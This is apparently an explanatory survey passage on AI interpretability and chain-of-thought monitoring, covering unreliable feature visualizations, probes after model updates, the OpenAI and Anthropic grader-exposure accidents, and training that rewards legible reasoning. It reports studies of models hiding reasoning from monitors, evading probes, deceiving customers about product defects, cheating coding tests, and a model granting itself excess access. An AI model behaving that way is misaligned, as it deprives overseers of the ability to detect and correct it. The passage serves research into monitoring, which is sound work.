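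Geirhos and colleagues also studied what the images that activate a unit most and least can reveal in principle. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, someone who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The researchers proved that seeing both images can't guarantee a smaller error for a neural network, or even for a function known to rise whenever its inputs rise. The images can guarantee a smaller error for a straight-line function of a single number, but people rarely need images to understand such a simple function. The proof only rules out guarantees, so visualizations may still be informative about many real units. The researchers recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

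A more ambitious approach, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to recover the algorithm that a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is only one algorithm to find. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

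They then tested the network's possible *circuits*, subsets of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

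The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because computing more gates leaves less spare capacity. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone still contained 3,209 working circuits.

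In these experiments the network stays the same and only the explanation varies, so they don't show that a network's internals can change. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that large language models may differ from these toy networks, and that having several explanations may not matter if each one lets people predict and control the model. Having several would matter to an overseer who had found both an innocent explanation and a worrying one. There is also some evidence that explanations of language models are unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers paraphrased the prompts used to define a behaviour and found markedly different circuits.

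### Making explanations wrong on purpose

The loan example depends on a redundant input, and images have far more redundancy. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns. Training determines how the output changes in the directions in which real images vary. It barely constrains how the output changes in the other directions, but the gradient includes those too.

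Suppose the data have *D* inputs but vary in only *d* independent ways. Anders and colleagues proved that, for any classifier and any desired explanation, another classifier gives the same output on all the data and has a gradient that matches the explanation to within a mean squared error of *d/D*. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 ways, the error would be at most 0.026, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1.

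The researchers also built such classifiers, whose explanations resembled the number 42 whatever the picture showed, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. Geirhos and colleagues similarly manipulated feature visualizations. They could make the units in a network's last layer appear to detect anything they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of one layer look nearly identical with no loss of accuracy.

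People who control a model can certainly make its feature visualizations misleading, at least if it is an image classifier. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't rely on feature visualization to audit a model someone else trained. But a proof that a misleading network exists doesn't show that training would produce one, and in these experiments the researchers aimed for a particular misleading result.

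Anders and colleagues propose fixing this by removing the part of the gradient that lies in directions the data don't cover. In the loan example, this gives all four versions the same explanation, with weights of 0.9, 0.086 and 0.034. The corrected explanation held up much better than the ordinary gradient, even when the researchers tried to manipulate it directly. However, working out which directions the data cover is difficult. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a standard set of small colour images, and the researchers expect it to be challenging and to need a lot of computation for larger images.

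Language models can also change in ways that stop a particular tool from reading their internals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models rewarded for evading activation probes evaded some probe designs but not others.

### What ordinary training does to probes

Most training doesn't involve a probe. Probes fitted before such training often get worse after it, as we would expect if the training still made the model's internals misleading.

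Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and then tested the unchanged probes. After quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and about one probe in seven became too inaccurate to use. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast. In one of its models, fine-tuning on just 256 examples about refusing requests lowered the probes' performance by 8.1 points.

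After a model is updated, an old probe can fail because the information is gone or because the model now encodes it differently. Fitting a new probe to the updated model helps tell these apart. Duan's new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so nearly all the information was still there. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled examples, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and learning to translate the new activations into the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

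In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) saw a more extreme version of this in small models. Probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps, and a similar translation restored it completely.

Other studies found much less change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them to later versions of the same models, some of them chat models and others trained on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model. The probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35°.

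A turn of that size can have little effect on how well the probe works. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests formed two equally round clouds, a turn of 30° would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them, lowering an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The models trained on the stronger model's examples kept more of the separation than this, probably because some of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

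Tsatsos's results may differ from Duan's because of what the probes detect. Tsatsos trained his on dangerous and harmless requests that share alarming words, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. Duan used the same set of requests for one of his four kinds of probe, and those were his most robust, with a large drop in only 8% of tests, compared with 57% for his probes for personal information. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes for truth also barely changed when researchers fine-tuned a model to play 30 different characters.

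A probe with a stable AUC can still raise more false alarms if the score that triggers an alarm stays fixed. Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. At the same threshold, the old probes flagged 38% to 68% of these requests in the models trained on the stronger model's examples, whereas concealment would have made them flag fewer.

Duan and Tsatsos did not study long runs of reinforcement learning, where concealment is the bigger worry. The closest evidence is in Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks and used probes to identify which label went with each of several items in a prompt. The accuracy of a probe fitted before training fell from 86% to 71%. The accuracy of new probes fitted during training fell only to 79%,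 so refitting recovered about half the loss.

The remaining loss could mean reinforcement learning made the information harder to read even though no probe affected the reward. But the model also got worse at recalling these pairs, dropping from 59% to 51% in a harder version of the task, so it may simply have kept track of them less well. This was a single training run, and the researchers have not yet released everything others would need to reproduce the result.

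Probes can also remain informative when a model's answers become less so. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six families of models whether humans or AI systems had written various German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and the answers got worse on average after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The same training mostly fixed the models' answers about whether negated statements were true. Several base models had answered these questions badly, although probes could tell the true statements from the false ones in every base model. In both cases, the training mainly changed how the models used what they represented. This counts against the idea that ordinary training routinely scrambles a model's internals, but it also means that a probe can detect information the model isn't using.

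So far, ordinary training mostly seems to make old probes out of date, and developers can deal with this by testing and refitting them after each update. Refitting requires correctly labelled examples, which are easy to get for harmful requests but much harder to get for a model's hidden intentions.

### Explanations that a network learns to write

The best evidence that ordinary training can make explanations wrong comes from explanations that are themselves learned through training. In a *natural-language autoencoder*, one network describes a model's activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction as close as possible. The idea is that a description must be accurate if it contains enough information to reconstruct the activations.

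But a private code works just as well. If the first network always writes "red" for blue and the second always reads it that way, the reconstruction is perfect even though the description is false. This gets the same reward as an honest description, just as different weights for income and tax gave the same loan scores.

Dingeto tested this on small models, using made-up stories whose facts he knew exactly. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that they were private, he gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had not trained with the first network. Between 53% and 89% of the coded wording had affected the original reconstruction, but only 8% to 23% affected the new one. True statements still affected both reconstructions.

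A published autoencoder for a larger language model produced descriptions that allowed good reconstructions, but Dingeto could detect an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of their specific claims. His test probably missed some effects, but the descriptions seemed to convey the general topic and fill in the details without much basis. He then rewarded the network for claims that affected the reconstruction. The score went up, mostly because the network learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement.

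## What happened when graders saw models' reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI found that strong penalties on a model's visible reasoning can stop the model from mentioning misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour. The effects of weaker pressure are less clear. Examples include a grader that sees the chain of thought in only a small share of attempts, a reward that depends only on the output, and a model that reads about monitors without any reward.

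In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had accidentally let graders see their models' reasoning. No company would want to risk a frontier model to find out how much training pressure makes its reasoning harder to understand.

### OpenAI's accident

OpenAI has a rule against grading reasoning, and it built a system to detect violations automatically. When it ran the system on past training runs, it found that graders had seen the chains of thought of several released models. These graders were language models that read a transcript of each attempt and gave it a score, which influenced the reward.

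Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report, and OpenAI revised it in response. According to the review, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders that saw its reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts. Even well-informed outsiders hadn't noticed the problem. In its earlier article about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of this kind of pressure.

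OpenAI first checked whether seeing the CoT had changed the graders' scores. Graders that saw the CoT agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without the CoT agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If the graders mostly ignored the CoT, training put little pressure on the models to change it.

OpenAI then measured the models' monitorability, using the method of Guan and colleagues, and found that it stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the accident had not affected the score. This comes close to the ideal experiment, which would compare two copies of a model, only one of them trained against its interpreter. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders can check some of this because OpenAI has added results from its full set of monitorability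 tests to the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card and released many of the tests, though some rely on private or restricted data.

OpenAI also graded CoTs on purpose in several experiments to see when models start to obscure their reasoning. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. Even so, the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the CoT sounded, didn't change.

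OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effects, and Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

### Effects too rare for the tests

Redwood calls the evidence moderately strong because it had been quite plausible that letting graders see the CoT would have a huge and obvious effect, and the evidence rules that out. The evidence doesn't rule out a small effect on the graders that adds up over a long training run.

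Suppose two graders who can't see the CoT disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ. If a third grader can see the CoT and changes its verdict 1% of the time because of it, OpenAI's comparison might not detect this effect. Redwood suggests a more sensitive measure, which is the average difference between scores given with and without the CoT, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

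The monitorability score can also miss changes in what a model's reasoning reveals, because it depends on whether a monitor can detect particular behaviours that the tests provoke, such as following a hint or cheating on an impossible task. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of its CoTs, and a grader that penalises it only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals but still reason about hints and impossible tasks as before, so its score would stay the same.

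If the grader saw 1.5% of attempts, the share of all attempts that receive this penalty is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 1.5 in 100,000. The figure in the review is 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high for this example. It is the right figure for another case that Redwood considers, in which seeing the CoT changes the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected attempts. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have contained about ten trillion tokens.

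| How often the CoT changes the verdict | Share of all attempts | Tokens in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of affected attempts | 1.5 in 100,000 | 150 million |
| 1% of affected attempts | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 billion |

This is why the scale of training matters. Redwood argues that a tiny fraction of a frontier run may exceed almost any published experiment, but it uses the larger share. With the corrected figure, the argument is weaker when applied to the rare remarks about power, though 150 million tokens is still as much as some academic training runs.

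In the toy model of concealment, grading a smaller share of attempts makes a penalised remark disappear from the CoT more slowly, but does not prevent it from disappearing. In each round, training multiplies a behaviour's share by *e* raised to the power of its payoff. Suppose a grader subtracts 1 point whenever it sees the remark. If the grader sees every CoT, the remark becomes 2.7 times rarer in one round. If the grader sees only 1.5% of them, the average penalty is 0.015 points, and the remark takes 46 rounds to become half as common and about 307 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its original frequency.

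But if writing the remark down helps the model earn more than 0.015 extra points on average, the remark becomes more common despite the penalty. Weak grading is therefore mainly a risk to remarks that the model doesn't need to write. Real networks may also be slower to unlearn a rare remark than this calculation implies, because they seldom write it and so have few examples to learn from.

Redwood similarly thinks that training against the CoT mostly makes a model less likely to write down thoughts when it doesn't need to, and does less to improve its ability to work without writing them. In the example of the power-seeking model, a monitor would therefore probably still notice an attempt to cause damage, but the developers would lose the stray remarks that might have alerted them earlier to the model's bad goals.

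The reviewer puts the chance that OpenAI's accident suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. If it did, OpenAI may have missed evidence of misalignment, and later models trained on these models' outputs could inherit the problem. OpenAI may have good reason to think this didn't happen, since its staff or automated monitors might well have noticed a model that mentioned alarming goals once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but couldn't explain why.

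So how convincing the evidence is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds the report very reasonable if the missing details support its conclusions, and "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI was selective about what it reported. The most important missing detail is how much RL the models went through, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI could partly make up for the missing details by repeating its experiments while tracking a remark the models rarely make.

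### Anthropic's larger exposure

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's CoT in about 8% of RL episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which predict which answers people would prefer. The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

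Anthropic says the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. In its review of the OpenAI accident, Redwood applies the 8% figure to all three models.

An earlier accident had also affected Opus 4.6, exposing less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood estimates that a few hours of work could have uncovered the larger error, for instance by inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of examples contain a CoT, the chance of finding at least one in 100 is more than 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 examples. For small errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the CoT in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

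Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It reports several results that bear on the question:

- The model solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning. This is good evidence that it wasn't using a private code for mathematics, but a paraphrase can't restore something that the model left out.
- In tests where the model had to carry out a secret side task, it wrote a long CoT and still escaped detection about 3.8% of the time. The rate for earlier models was about zero.
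- When an investigator tried to get a secret password out of the model over a long conversation, it did worse at keeping the secret than Opus 4.6.

These comparisons can't establish whether the side-task result is damage from the 8%. Mythos Preview is far more capable than Opus 4.6, so it might have become better at such tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 also trained with the same error. Anthropic's accident was several times larger than the one that affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, but we learn less from it because Anthropic did not report a rerun without the error.

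Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's CoT gives a complete account of its reasoning. But if the CoT doesn't legibly discuss a topic, Anthropic expects that the model hasn't done any long, step-by-step reasoning about it, because the model would have had to fit that reasoning into a single pass through its layers. Even if this is true, the CoT could still omit a short thought that mattered a great deal.

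### Pressure that arrives through the output

Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning in the CoT than OpenAI's do. He thinks Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but not mainly because of the accidents. He suspects spillover, because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output and sometimes reason in the answer, where graders are supposed to see it.

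Anthropic describes the same possibility. Mythos Preview's messages to users occasionally contain text that resembles its private reasoning. Training that makes those messages more user-friendly could also make the reasoning more user-friendly, and the model might then mention secrets there less often.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when a reward depends only on the output but pays for the wrong thing. They started with three open models and trained two copies of each on the same prompts. One copy earned its reward by doing what the prompt asked, and the other by doing something else:

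| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the wrong reward paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Fair scores for two responses that people liked equally | Favouring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude |
| Coding | A correct program | Passing some of the tests but not all |

With the wrong reward, the models ended up cheating in 87% of attempts on average. The other copies' outputs met the same definition of cheating in 5% of attempts, all in the coding task, where an honest program can also fail some tests. A monitor that read the CoT flagged only 18% of the cheating. Some responses were three times the length limit, although their CoT was mostly about how to stay within it. The monitor's g-mean² was at most 0.34 for any combination of model and task, and flipping a coin would score about 0.25.

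Yan and Hewitt conclude that a flawed reward is enough to degrade monitorability. But their models hardly cheated before this training, so their CoTs contained no admissions for the training to remove. The outputs changed while much of the reasoning kept discussing the prompt. A monitor misses this cheating just as it would miss concealed cheating, but the models didn't have to learn concealment, because writing too many words is a very simple way to cheat and takes no written reasoning.

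The experiment was also harsher than most real training. The wrong reward gave no points for following instructions in the writing and coding tasks, and in the judging task it gave 0.6 points for perfectly fair scores and 1 point for the bias it favoured. In practice, a flawed grader usually rewards both honest work and cheating. Scores on coding, the most realistic of the three tasks, varied widely between training runs. For one model, the average and standard deviation were both 0.27.

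These results took very little training. The writing task used at most about 126 million tokens per run, less than the 150 million in Redwood's example of the rare remarks. The comparison is rough, because the wrong reward applied to every attempt and frontier models are much larger, but it suggests that even small shares of a frontier run deserve attention.

There is also some evidence that the effects of output rewards can spread to new tasks. Bakker and Anwar cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to obscure their reasoning when only their outputs were supervised, and then did so on tasks they hadn't seen in training.

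Developers can't avoid grading outputs, but they can choose what else to reward. After early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions inside the company, such as giving themselves more access than they should have had, Anthropic added training tasks that tempt the model to do such things and penalise it if it does. These tasks offer no reward for finishing the job, so that the model gains nothing by misbehaving more covertly. In the toy model, withholding that reward removes the 1 point that misbehaviour earned, so concealed misbehaviour scores −0.5, while a system that does nothing wrong scores at least zero.

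Models can also inherit habits from other models. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's behavioural training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood notes that OpenAI also sometimes trains its models on their predecessors' outputs, and the lifecycle study by Pachocki and colleagues found that model-generated data can make a CoT more controllable. A developer that stops grading reasoning today may therefore still be training on outputs shaped by grading it did years ago.

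Redwood thinks that spillover and inheritance may both matter more than OpenAI's accident did. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the rule against grading CoTs, since CoTs might not stay monitorable even if companies follow the rule perfectly.

### Learning about monitors from documents

A model can start hiding its reasoning without any reward for doing so. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels fine-tuned eight models on invented documents. The first set taught each model to hide known product defects from customers. The researchers then trained one copy of each model on more documents of the same kind, and another copy on documents about a monitor that checks the CoT for signs of this deception and has the model shut down if it finds any. Both copies were trained on the same number of documents, and none of the documents contained an example CoT.

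In all eight models, the copy that had read about the monitor got away with more deception. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

| | Read more about defects | Read about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived and caught | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceived and not caught | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| Share of deception caught | 96% | 32% |

Bakker and Anwar followed the same procedure with the same model and got a similar result, with a monitor catching 39.5% of the deceptive answers.

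To test whether the model had stopped thinking about the defect and was deceiving customers out of habit, Haskins and colleagues switched off its reasoning. The copy that knew about the monitor then deceived customers only 16.6% of the time, less than the 25.7% of the time it deceived them without being caught when it could reason. The CoT therefore seems to have helped it deceive, even though the text revealed less. Another language model judged whether each CoT could have come from a case where the product had no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the CoTs from the copy that hadn't read about the monitor, but for only 38.4% of those from the copy that had. That copy often wrote in general terms about what information to share with the customer.

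The effect was much smaller when the model needed its reasoning. In a harder task, the model had to construct a full command to leak login details. For gpt-oss-120b, reading about the monitor reduced detection by only 7.4% on turns where the model leaked something, compared with 22.5% on other turns. This is consistent with the view that pressure on a CoT mostly removes reasoning the model doesn't need.

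Models that were better at shaping their CoTs on request also hid their deception better. The correlation was strong (0.80) but came from only eight models. If it holds more widely, GPT-6 Astra, which has high CoT controllability, may also be good at hiding deception.

Reading about monitors can also help models learn to evade them faster under direct pressure. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b with RL on coding problems that it could solve by cheating, and penalised it whenever a monitor noticed cheating in its CoT. Versions that had read about the monitor learned to cheat without detection about 40% faster than the others. The amount of pressure a CoT can withstand therefore depends partly on what the model already knows, so an amount that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

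Haskins and colleagues present their results as showing that this can happen, and don't claim that it is likely in today's models. Ordinary pretraining data also contains discussions of monitoring, but they are far less concentrated. The monitor was probably simpler than the ones companies use, and the models may only have learned to avoid concepts that the documents associated with trouble.

A commenter on the study suggested another innocent explanation. The documents included an instruction not to confirm internal information to outsiders, and the model may have applied that instruction to its CoT once it learned that an outsider might read it. The commenter also pointed out that the text alone can't show whether the model knew about the defect and hid it, or had stopped thinking about it.

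### What probes can still detect

Probes may find information that a model has left out of its text. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* tested this on open models trained with a reward that combined success at the task with a monitor's verdict. The paper reports that after the models had learned to cheat without triggering the monitor, linear probes still caught a large share of the cheating. This was true both in programming problems that the models could have solved honestly and in a task where only cheating could earn the reward.

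So the training had removed the evidence from the text but not from the activations. This is encouraging, but the reward depended on the text monitor and not on the probes, so nothing in training rewarded evading the probes. The researchers also knew which attempts were cheats because they had built the tasks. A developer who doesn't know what a model is hiding would find it much harder to collect examples for fitting a probe.

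The same study found that cheating made the activations during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer. A probe fitted to one might therefore work poorly on the other, so it makes sense to test it on both.

Probes also did better than text monitors on a model that nobody had trained to hide anything. Bakker and Anwar stopped a model partway through its CoT and tried to predict whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing scores 50%.

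| Set of harmful requests | Weaker text monitor | Stronger text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe outperformed the stronger monitor by 4 to 8 percentage points. Some of that gap may be due to training, since probes are trained on labelled examples of what they have to predict, while the monitors were general-purpose language models. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of security analyses, it did about as well as their probes.

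If a probe detected the product defect in the model's activations while the CoT avoided the subject, the model would still be representing the defect. But a model can represent something without using it, as Laubrock found with texts written by humans and AI. To show that the model was hiding its reasons, researchers would also have to remove that information from the activations and see whether the model stopped deceiving the customer.

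## Whether training can reward being understood

A developer can put a monitor's verdict into the reward in two ways. One is to reward the system when the monitor clears it, which can teach concealment. The other is to reward the system when the monitor's verdict turns out to be correct.

| What the system does | Reward for being cleared | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and hides it | 1 | 0 |
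| Cheats openly | 0 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 1 | 1 |

Hiding no longer helps the system under the second reward, but open cheating now earns as much reward as honest work. The developer also has to know which attempts were cheats, and could then penalise cheating instead. The hope is that a system trained to be understood where developers can check it will stay understandable where they can't.

### Provers and verifiers

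An early attempt used school mathematics, which is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on word problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

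The researchers then trained the model to play two roles, depending on its instructions. It earned reward for convincing a verifier with correct solutions in the *helpful* role and with wrong solutions in the *sneaky* role. The verifier was a much smaller model, about a thousandth of the size in the main experiment.

In each round, the researchers first trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier provers. They then trained the prover against that verifier on a different set of problems. Both models started afresh each round, so only the verifier's training examples accumulated, and these included more and more of the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

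The reward that worked best depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem. Call this distance *V*. A helpful solution earns *V* if it is correct and −*V* if it is wrong, and any solution that scores below average earns −1. If an above-average solution has probability *c* of being correct, its average reward is

c × V − (1 − c) × V = (2c − 1) × V

The prover therefore gains from sounding more convincing only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

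Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as before training, and more of them were correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The evidence on how well people could check the solutions is fairly solid, since it comes from nearly 16,000 judgements by about 70 people.

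The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones contained a single subtle mistake that people found harder to spot. That comparison comes from a pilot study with ten people and some design flaws. Both provers are the same network with different instructions, so a developer who releases the helpful one also releases a model trained to write convincing wrong answers.

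When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with repetitive phrases. A verifier the same size as the prover stopped getting harder to fool, and the solutions became hard to read. The researchers had not tuned these runs carefully, but they suspect that training can't work with a very weak verifier. If so, it is unclear how long people could serve as the verifier for models that keep improving.

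Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, so it only weakly supports the idea that the reward must depend on correctness as well.

The method needs problems with known answers, and it makes a solution easy to check without showing how the model reached it. The researchers suggest letting one model reason however it likes and training another to turn the result into a readable proof, partly because pressure on the chain of thought might encourage a model to hide its intentions. Such a proof would help someone check an answer, but it would not help a monitor find out why an agent took an action.

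### A reward for informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar reward the CoT itself, with no verifier and no known answers. For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, each with its own CoT and output. The training program then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the CoTs. The reward for attempt *i* is

r_i = (1 / |o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) × Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

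Here *x* is the prompt, *z_i* and *o_i* are attempt *i*'s CoT and output, |o_i| is the output's length in tokens, *n* is the number of attempts, and π is the probability the model assigns.

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one ends in the one-token output "yes". The probability of "yes" is 0.8 after that attempt's own CoT and 0.2 after each of the other three, so the average over the four is 0.35. The reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If "yes" were equally likely after all four CoTs, reading them wouldn't help predict the output, and the reward would be zero. If "yes" had a probability of 0.2 after its own CoT and 0.8 after each of the others, the reward would be about −1.18.

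Averaged over many attempts, this estimates the mutual information between the CoT and the output. The sign of the same kind of term determined whether Alice shared or hid her goal. Dividing by length stops the model from getting more reward just by writing longer outputs.

The average could rise because clear CoTs become clearer while the worst ones don't improve. Bakker and Anwar therefore cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group of attempts, so improving the CoTs that are already most informative earns no extra reward. In every comparison they ran, the cap gave better monitorability scores than rewarding the plain average, both overall and for the worst CoTs.

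A model could also earn this reward with a private code, for instance by writing about sunsets whenever it was about to cheat. The researchers make this costly by penalising changes in which outputs follow a given CoT, compared with the model before this training. They measure the change with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If only two outputs are possible, and the probability of one of them moves from *p* to *p + d*, the divergence is

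d² / (p × (1 − p))

Suppose the original model cheats 10% of the time after a CoT about sunsets. Raising this to 20% counts as a change of 0.11, and raising it to 90% counts as 7.1. The main coding experiment had a limit of 0.4 on such changes, which would allow a rise to about 29%. The model can still choose different CoTs freely, as long as each one leads to roughly the same outputs as before.

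This protects whatever meanings the original model uses. If that model already had a private code, the constraint would help preserve it.

### What the reward recovered

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on models whose CoTs had become less monitorable in different ways. In the first test, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter CoTs on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A language-model judge graded the CoTs from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, and they combined the two grades into a monitorability score. This training lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48.

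The new training recovered more than half of that loss and kept most of the reduction in tokens. It used only GPQA questions, but some of the benefit carried over to MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition).

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

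The gain on GPQA is only about 0.18 points on the four-point scale, because compression hadn't done much damage by this measure. The judge played no part in the training, so the model wasn't trained to get high scores from it. There was also no sign that greater legibility reduced accuracy. Compression had cut the model's accuracy on AIME from 78% to 59%, and the new training raised it to 64%. The improvement does require more tokens.

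The second experiment began with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that had learned, in training against a monitor, to cheat without revealing it in its CoT. The model had to write Python functions that passed two visible tests, and its code counted as cheating if it passed those but failed the full set. The new training gave no reward for passing tests or for the monitor's verdict.

| | Before | After, with the constraint | After, without it |
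|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Attempts that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheats the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| False alarms on other attempts | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With the constraint, the number of undetected cheats in 1,000 attempts would fall from about 851 to 167. Most of that drop is due to less cheating. If the monitor still caught only 1.4% of cheats, about 262 would go undetected, so better detection accounts for the other 95 or so of the reduction. The monitor still misses nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats.

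The version without the constraint scored higher on g-mean², at about 0.44 compared with 0.36, but it passed all the tests less than half as often, and its results varied widely between runs. Many of its attempts had changed from cheating to ordinary wrong answers.

The third test used the customer-service model that had learned from invented documents to hide product defects. After the new training, it denied known defects in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of these lies, up from 39.5%. Detection also rose from 38.6% to 92.6% in scenarios where the model lied both before and after training, so the monitor did not improve only because the lies that were hardest to catch had disappeared. The improvement in honesty was less stable. Denials fell to 14.1% by step 500 but rose again by step 700, with large differences between runs.

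### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

The coding model cheated much less even though the reward doesn't refer to cheating. Bakker and Anwar explain that a CoT can become more informative in two ways. In *revelation*, the model still cheats, but its CoT now describes the cheat. In *replacement*, the model switches to a different kind of attempt, in which an ordinary CoT leads to ordinary code.

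To find out which had happened, they had each version of the model write code from the other version's CoTs. The old model passed all the tests in 12.0% of attempts with its own CoTs, but in 47.6% with CoTs from the retrained model. The retrained model did hardly any better with those CoTs, at 48.2%. So the old model could already turn a good CoT into good code, and the training mainly taught it to write such CoTs. This is mostly replacement, although the cheats that remained were also easier to detect.

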